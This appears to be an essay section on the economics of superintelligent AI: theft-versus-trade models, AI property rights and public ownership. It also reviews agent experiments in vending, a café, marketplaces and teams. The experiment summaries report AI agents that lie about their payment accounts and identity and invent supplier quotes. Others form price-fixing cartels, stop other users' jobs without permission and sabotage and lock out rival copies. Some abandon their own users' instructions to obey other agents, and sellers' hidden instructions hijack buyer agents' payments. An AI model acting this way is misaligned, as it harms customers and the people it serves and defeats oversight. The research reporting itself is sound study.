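The economist Henry Thompson, of the University of Mississippi, grants most of these pessimistic assumptions and asks what a selfish superintelligence would do. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first circulated in November 2025, imagines an AI that places no value on human welfare and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. Thompson analyses four situations, most of them worse for people than the one before.

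| Situation | AI's outcomes, best to worst | People's outcomes, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | steal without punishment; trade; steal and suffer punishment | trade; then either pay for punishment or accept the loss |
| People can flee to a rival AI | steal everything; skim; take from those who remain; trade | trade; lose a part; flee; resist in vain; lose everything |
| One AI and no escape | steal everything; tax; take from a poorer population; trade | trade; pay tax; lose everything |
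| A single meeting | steal a surplus; trade; ignore people; steal from people with no surplus | trade; keep a surplus in peace; live at subsistence; lose a little; lose a lot |

**Punishment.** The threat of punishment deters theft only if people would be better off carrying it out. Suppose the AI would gain 10 from theft or 2 from trade, and would lose 5 if punished. People would lose 8 from the theft. If they would lose only 6 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it, and an AI that foresees this will trade. If they would lose 9, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal.

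**Rivals.** Now the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control other territory. People leave if the AI takes everything, and they stay if it only skims, meaning that it takes part of what they produce. Write *S* for what the AI gets in a round when it takes everything, *T* for what it gets by skimming and *s* for what it gets in later rounds after people have fled. If it values a unit in the next round at δ units today, skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), while stealing at once is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). It therefore skims if

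δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 3, δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57, for the AI to skim rather than steal. An AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 60 from skimming and 37 from stealing, so it skims. One with a δ of 0.5 gets 12 from skimming and 13 from stealing, so it steals. The result also depends on the rivals taking less from newcomers than the first AI would, and on the AIs not agreeing to divide the people among themselves.

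Even if there is only one AI and nobody can leave, people who lose everything have less reason or ability to produce, so later thefts yield less. The condition is the same as before, except that *T* now stands for a tax. Thompson compares the AI to a dictator who keeps his subjects productive because he expects to tax them for a long time. Some safety researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the short term, to make them easier to shut down. Thompson concludes that this might backfire by making them steal.

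He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can live indefinitely. But an AI that can invest what it steals must also consider the return. If its resources double every round, one unit now is worth two in the next round, so it should act as if δ were 0.5 even if it is perfectly patient. In the example above, it would steal. The fast growth that defines a Singularity could therefore lead even a very patient AI to steal.

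In the last situation, the AI meets people only once, so it has no future income from them to protect and will steal any surplus they produce. They can instead produce just enough to live on and offer to make more zinc if the AI pays first. Suppose trade is worth 2 to the AI, ignoring people is worth 1.5, and stealing from people with no surplus is worth 1. The AI will pay in advance if it values a unit delivered later at least 0.75 (1.5/2) as much as a unit today. Otherwise it ignores them, and they live at subsistence. Thompson based this on an economic study of precolonial west central Africa, where traders without protection dealt with bandits on credit.

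Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot impose credible punishment, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. The other outcomes can still be terrible. He acknowledges that the patient monopolist could be a slave-owner who feeds and educates people only as far as this increases what they produce.

### If the AI doesn't need the miners

The last three situations depend on people producing something that the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. Thompson argues in a footnote that comparative advantage will make this true. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but it would gain more by spending its computing power on interstellar engineering and leaving the mining to them.

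As with Hanson's argument about trade, this works only while the AI's capacity is scarce. Suppose a mine yields 100 tonnes a year, and the human miners must keep 40 to live and have a reason to work, which leaves 60 for the AI to tax. If robots could run the mine for the equivalent of 5 tonnes, the AI would get 95 by replacing the miners. In the formula, *s* would then be larger than *T*, and no value of δ below 1 could satisfy the condition. Patience would give the AI more reason to replace the miners, since it would value the extra 35 tonnes in every future year. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands made a similar calculation in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they evicted tenant farmers because sheep brought in more rent.

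Withholding labour would not help either, because the AI could take the mine even if people refused to dig the zinc. Thompson's model is most useful for an early period in which AIs still depend on people to run chip factories and power stations. After that, the result depends on a fourth condition, that people cost less than the machines that could replace them. Thompson suggests that people could bribe an AI that needs nothing from them not to harm them, but they would have to offer something it couldn't make or take for itself.

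Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would hesitate to seize human wealth because this might damage the capital markets they relied on themselves. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he contrasts this idea, which doesn't depend on human work, with that of Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who expect AIs to want to hire people for jobs such as maintaining data centres. Assadi thinks people could live entirely on income from property.

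Suppose AIs own 99% of all wealth and people own 1%. If the AIs seized the human share, and the resulting nervousness among AI owners cost them the equivalent of 0.1% of their wealth every year, the present value of those losses at an interest rate of 5% would be about twice the gain. At an interest rate of 100%, it would be only a tenth of the gain, so fast growth again favours theft.

AI owners might also not become nervous. Henry VIII seized the English monasteries' land in the 1530s and sold much of it to private buyers, who felt secure enough to pay for it. Zvi Mowshowitz expects AIs to be similarly selective, taking human property while respecting one another's. The protection Assadi describes would be stronger if human and AI property were hard to separate, for example because people and AIs held shares in the same companies.

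### Public ownership and control

A government could also take over the leading AI companies, tax them, or decide whom their AIs obey. Trammell and Patel point out that if large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones, the most efficient arrangement might be for the state to own everything and share the income equally. AI managers could still compete, try out new products and respond to prices under state ownership, so this would not require central planning. This resembles Lange's market socialism with AIs as the managers, and it would avoid the problem of cheating only if the AIs were honest.

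Trammell and Patel also mention a less drastic proposal by Nick Bostrom from 2025. The United States and other leading countries would merge their most advanced AI projects into a few very large companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. The companies would sell shares to the public, so ordinary savers could own part of them. The proposal would keep shareholders and profits but remove most of the competition.

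OpenAI once had a private version of public ownership, in which early investors could earn at most 100 times their investment and any further profit would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. If investors had put in $10 billion and the company had earned $100 trillion, they would have received $1 trillion and the non-profit $99 trillion. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and criticised OpenAI's plan to change it. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the arrangement with ordinary shares and gave its foundation about a quarter of them.

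Taxes could achieve much the same as public ownership if governments could collect them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a small tax on an automated economy would support everyone in great comfort, and that the major powers could enforce it on Earth if they wanted to. He was much more critical of a wealth tax proposed for California in 2026, because start-up founders would owe tax on shares they could not sell and could avoid it by leaving the state. Musk's proposal for Treasury cheques does not address who would pay for them.

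Direct control of AIs could matter more than ownership or taxes. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wondered whether anyone had asked the US government to check whom AI models would obey if their developer and the government disagreed. A polite letter from the White House might be enough to change the models' instructions now, which could decide who held power later. A company whose AIs obeyed the state would be under state control even if private shareholders still received all the profits.

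Who controlled the state would then matter a great deal. Laine shared the concern behind gradual disempowerment, that a government which no longer needed its people would have less reason to treat them well. Trammell and Patel thought democracy could survive, because people can have power by being able to destroy things as well as by being useful. Jan Kulveit disagreed, arguing that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government afraid of them would have reason to keep its population small and closely confined.

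Trammell and Patel would rather redistribute capital than only the income from it, so that people would not depend entirely on whoever sent the payments. Someone who owned a few robots could still use them if a hostile government stopped her cheques, as long as the robots obeyed her and not the government.

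## AI agents tested as shopkeepers, traders and teams, 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of an automated economy assume that AIs can manage a business, make deals and work together. Since 2025, researchers have tested these abilities on a small scale with AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email and web search. The tests show which parts of running an economy recent models can already handle. Because the tests took place under human law, and people owned the machines and the money, they can't show whether property or markets would survive without human enforcement.

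### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety, simulated a business in which each individual task is easy. Each model received $500 and a vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Other programs simulated the suppliers and calculated how many customers would buy at each price.

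Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst result was $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it tried to fill the machine before the goods had arrived, decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the model's memory filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

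A second version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 took the lead with $11,182, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 5 made about 18% of that, though the $63,000 is an estimate rather than a person's actual score.

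Newer models have not always earned more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than earlier versions but no longer deceived people to earn it. In an Andon chart from the AI Engineer conference (2026), Claude Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.7 and two models from other companies.

The test mostly measures whether a model can do routine work for a year without losing track. Its customers follow a formula with some random variation, so it has little of the uncertainty that Knight thought profit came from. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests, with online shops and a supermarket, that other researchers had built by October 2026.

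### Project Vend

In early 2025 Andon and Anthropic also tested a real shop, putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Andon's staff acted as its wholesaler and filled the shelves.

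Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and for a time it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, it agreed to end the discounts but brought them back within days.

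According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 went much better. The business opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools and fixed procedures. For example, Claudius could now always see what an item had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

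Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved special treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic said the manager had many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. Patel's copied managers could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

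The agents also needed people to keep them within the law. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A person had to approve every purchase.

Most of the failures of early 2025 were poor evidence of how models released a few months later would perform. The experiment provides much less evidence about how a company without human owners would do, because Anthropic and Andon covered the losses and stepped in whenever something went badly wrong.

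### An AI-managed café

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which gives no profit figure. In April 2026 the company opened a café in Stockholm. An agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model, managed the café, and human baristas made the coffee.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a capable AI manager, Mona, which read the lease, drew up a list of tasks, advertised for staff, turned down weak applicants and hired two baristas. Mona sold one customer 300 coffee vouchers for $952, or about $3.17 each, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. Revenue in the first 14 days was over $4,000.

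The headline was premature. The café had started with more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that less than $5,000 was left, after sales of about $5,700. Much of the money went on setting up, so these figures can't show whether the café made or lost money in an ordinary week. Some of it went on mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

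At Andon's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon is formally their employer, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Software therefore does much of the manager's job in these businesses, while people still bear the owner's legal duties and financial risk.

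### A marketplace of agents

Shahidi and colleagues predicted that agents would make it much cheaper to find and deal with outsiders. Microsoft researchers tested something close to this in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers wanted particular dishes and features such as parking or live music. Their agents could search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

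An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a meal usually costs $20, an agent that pays $18 leaves its customer $22 better off if the order is right, but $18 worse off if a dish is missing.

When the platform gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements. But increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

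Every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. A restaurant could gain 10 to 30 times more business by answering first, so it had more reason to speed up its replies than to lower its prices. A platform might fix much of this by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together.

Some sellers in the experiment cheated by inventing awards, making up reviews or hiding instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. These tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating seller.

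Later models are better at spotting liars. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But the scouts followed a script, whereas sellers in a market of superintelligences would improve along with the buyers. Neither experiment can show which side would gain more.

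### Price-fixing

Andon's *Vending-Bench Arena* has several agents compete at the same location and lets them email one another. In a July 2026 round, three models could buy drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

Economists have long known that such agreements break down because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest, and each bottle costs the seller $1.50. If three machines all charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192 until the others cut their prices too, which benefits customers.

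Sol finished that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also invented quotes from rival suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It noted that price-fixing might break American competition law but later proposed price floors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

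AI agents may not need to communicate directly to coordinate prices. Anthropic gave between three and eight Claude agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they watched a public price list and matched one another's prices to the penny.

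A market in which every seller colluded would still have private firms, prices and large profits. It would have less of what Branwen valued in competition, because high prices could keep badly run firms in business. The agents in these tests were told to make as much money as possible and had little reason to fear a regulator, so they are poor evidence about agents with stricter training or supervision. Greater intelligence could help cartel members detect secret discounts sooner, but it could also help a cheating member hide them.

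### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Larger teams of agents don't always perform better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that Yubin Kim and co-authors (2025) compared 260 ways of organising agents and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Mert Cemri and co-authors (2025) traced the failures of teams of agents to faulty design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results.

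Teams of agents do well when they can divide the work. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used a large number of agents for its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used four times as much computing and could search more of the code. In the parts both groups searched, the cost per flaw was about the same.

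In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved team. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $144,500, or $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

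A single agent put more weight on catching sepsis than a team of nine did. With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. The gap therefore did not consistently grow or shrink as models became more capable.

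In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. The agents were less likely to test the complete program, and those that saw patients going untreated often treated this as somebody else's job. Statistically, 84% of the gap was accounted for by whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give every agent written safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

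This resembles Critch's production web, in which each company does its own job and nobody is responsible for the result. It also supports Coase's view of why firms use authority. But the experiment covered only Claude models, and the agents worked from separate job descriptions without seeing one another's reasoning. Copies able to share everything they knew might not have the same problem. The tests do not measure coordination in a way that shows how far AI teams are from the threshold for giant firms in Imas, Koh and Legg's model.

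### One agent for everyone, or one each

Srinivasan's agents all worked for the same employer. Paliskara and colleagues compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. In one task, up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and the agents had to work out from each request how urgent it was. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, so each booking meant moving somebody else's. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

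| Task | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients whose details arrive over several calls | bookings that succeeded | 85% | 70% |

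The separate agents could send each other messages. When Paliskara and colleagues removed messaging from the computing task, the score fell from 30% to 7%. At the clinic, however, Opus 5's agents did better without messages, because they could still read a shared calendar and patient notes. Hayek thought prices let people coordinate without talking to one another, and a good shared record can evidently help agents do the same.

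The separate agents had no market, so the results are weaker evidence for central planning than they appear. Computing time had no price, so a researcher with an urgent job could not pay another to wait. Coase and Hayek would both have expected poor coordination among agents with neither a manager nor prices. The single agent also had an easier job than a real planner, because it received every request and no user had learned to exaggerate.

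Ownership was also weak, because any agent could stop another user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did so without permission four to seven times per run on average, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, though the users whose jobs were stopped would not necessarily have benefited.

Several of the failures had simple remedies. Adding a leader who ranked the jobs by value let groups of four and eight Claude agents beat the single agent. Stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In a third task, agents arranging group meals and trips often placed the order before reading messages that had already arrived. When the software made them read the messages first, they got 73% of previously failed Opus 5 orders right, compared with 46%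 when they retried without that requirement.

Faults like these are better evidence of how people set up AI teams in 2026 than of what a superintelligence could do. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams still relied on clever instructions and predicts that developers will train later models for teamwork.

### When every agent has the same idea

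Copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same moment, which can be a problem when they work together. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In another, agents with no means of coordinating had to share a system with limited capacity. They each sent it up to 30 requests a second, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

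*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a way to make copies of a model behave differently. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. When all the agents had the same information, groups running OpenAI's Sol completed six jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about five. Gemini groups also reached 7.25 with different numbers, but Claude Haiku agents all kept making the same choice.

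A charge for each request might also have prevented the flood, because an agent with a limited budget would have saved its requests for jobs that mattered. The charge could be an internal accounting figure, like a planner's shadow price.

Anthropic also studied agents whose orders conflicted. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon sabotaged each other's work, shutting down rival programs and locking rivals out of the computer. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or went unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then let them back in.

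Several runs with Mythos 5 agents provide some evidence that more capable AIs might settle disputes among themselves without a court. In these runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest and use the winner's programming language. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for rules that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.
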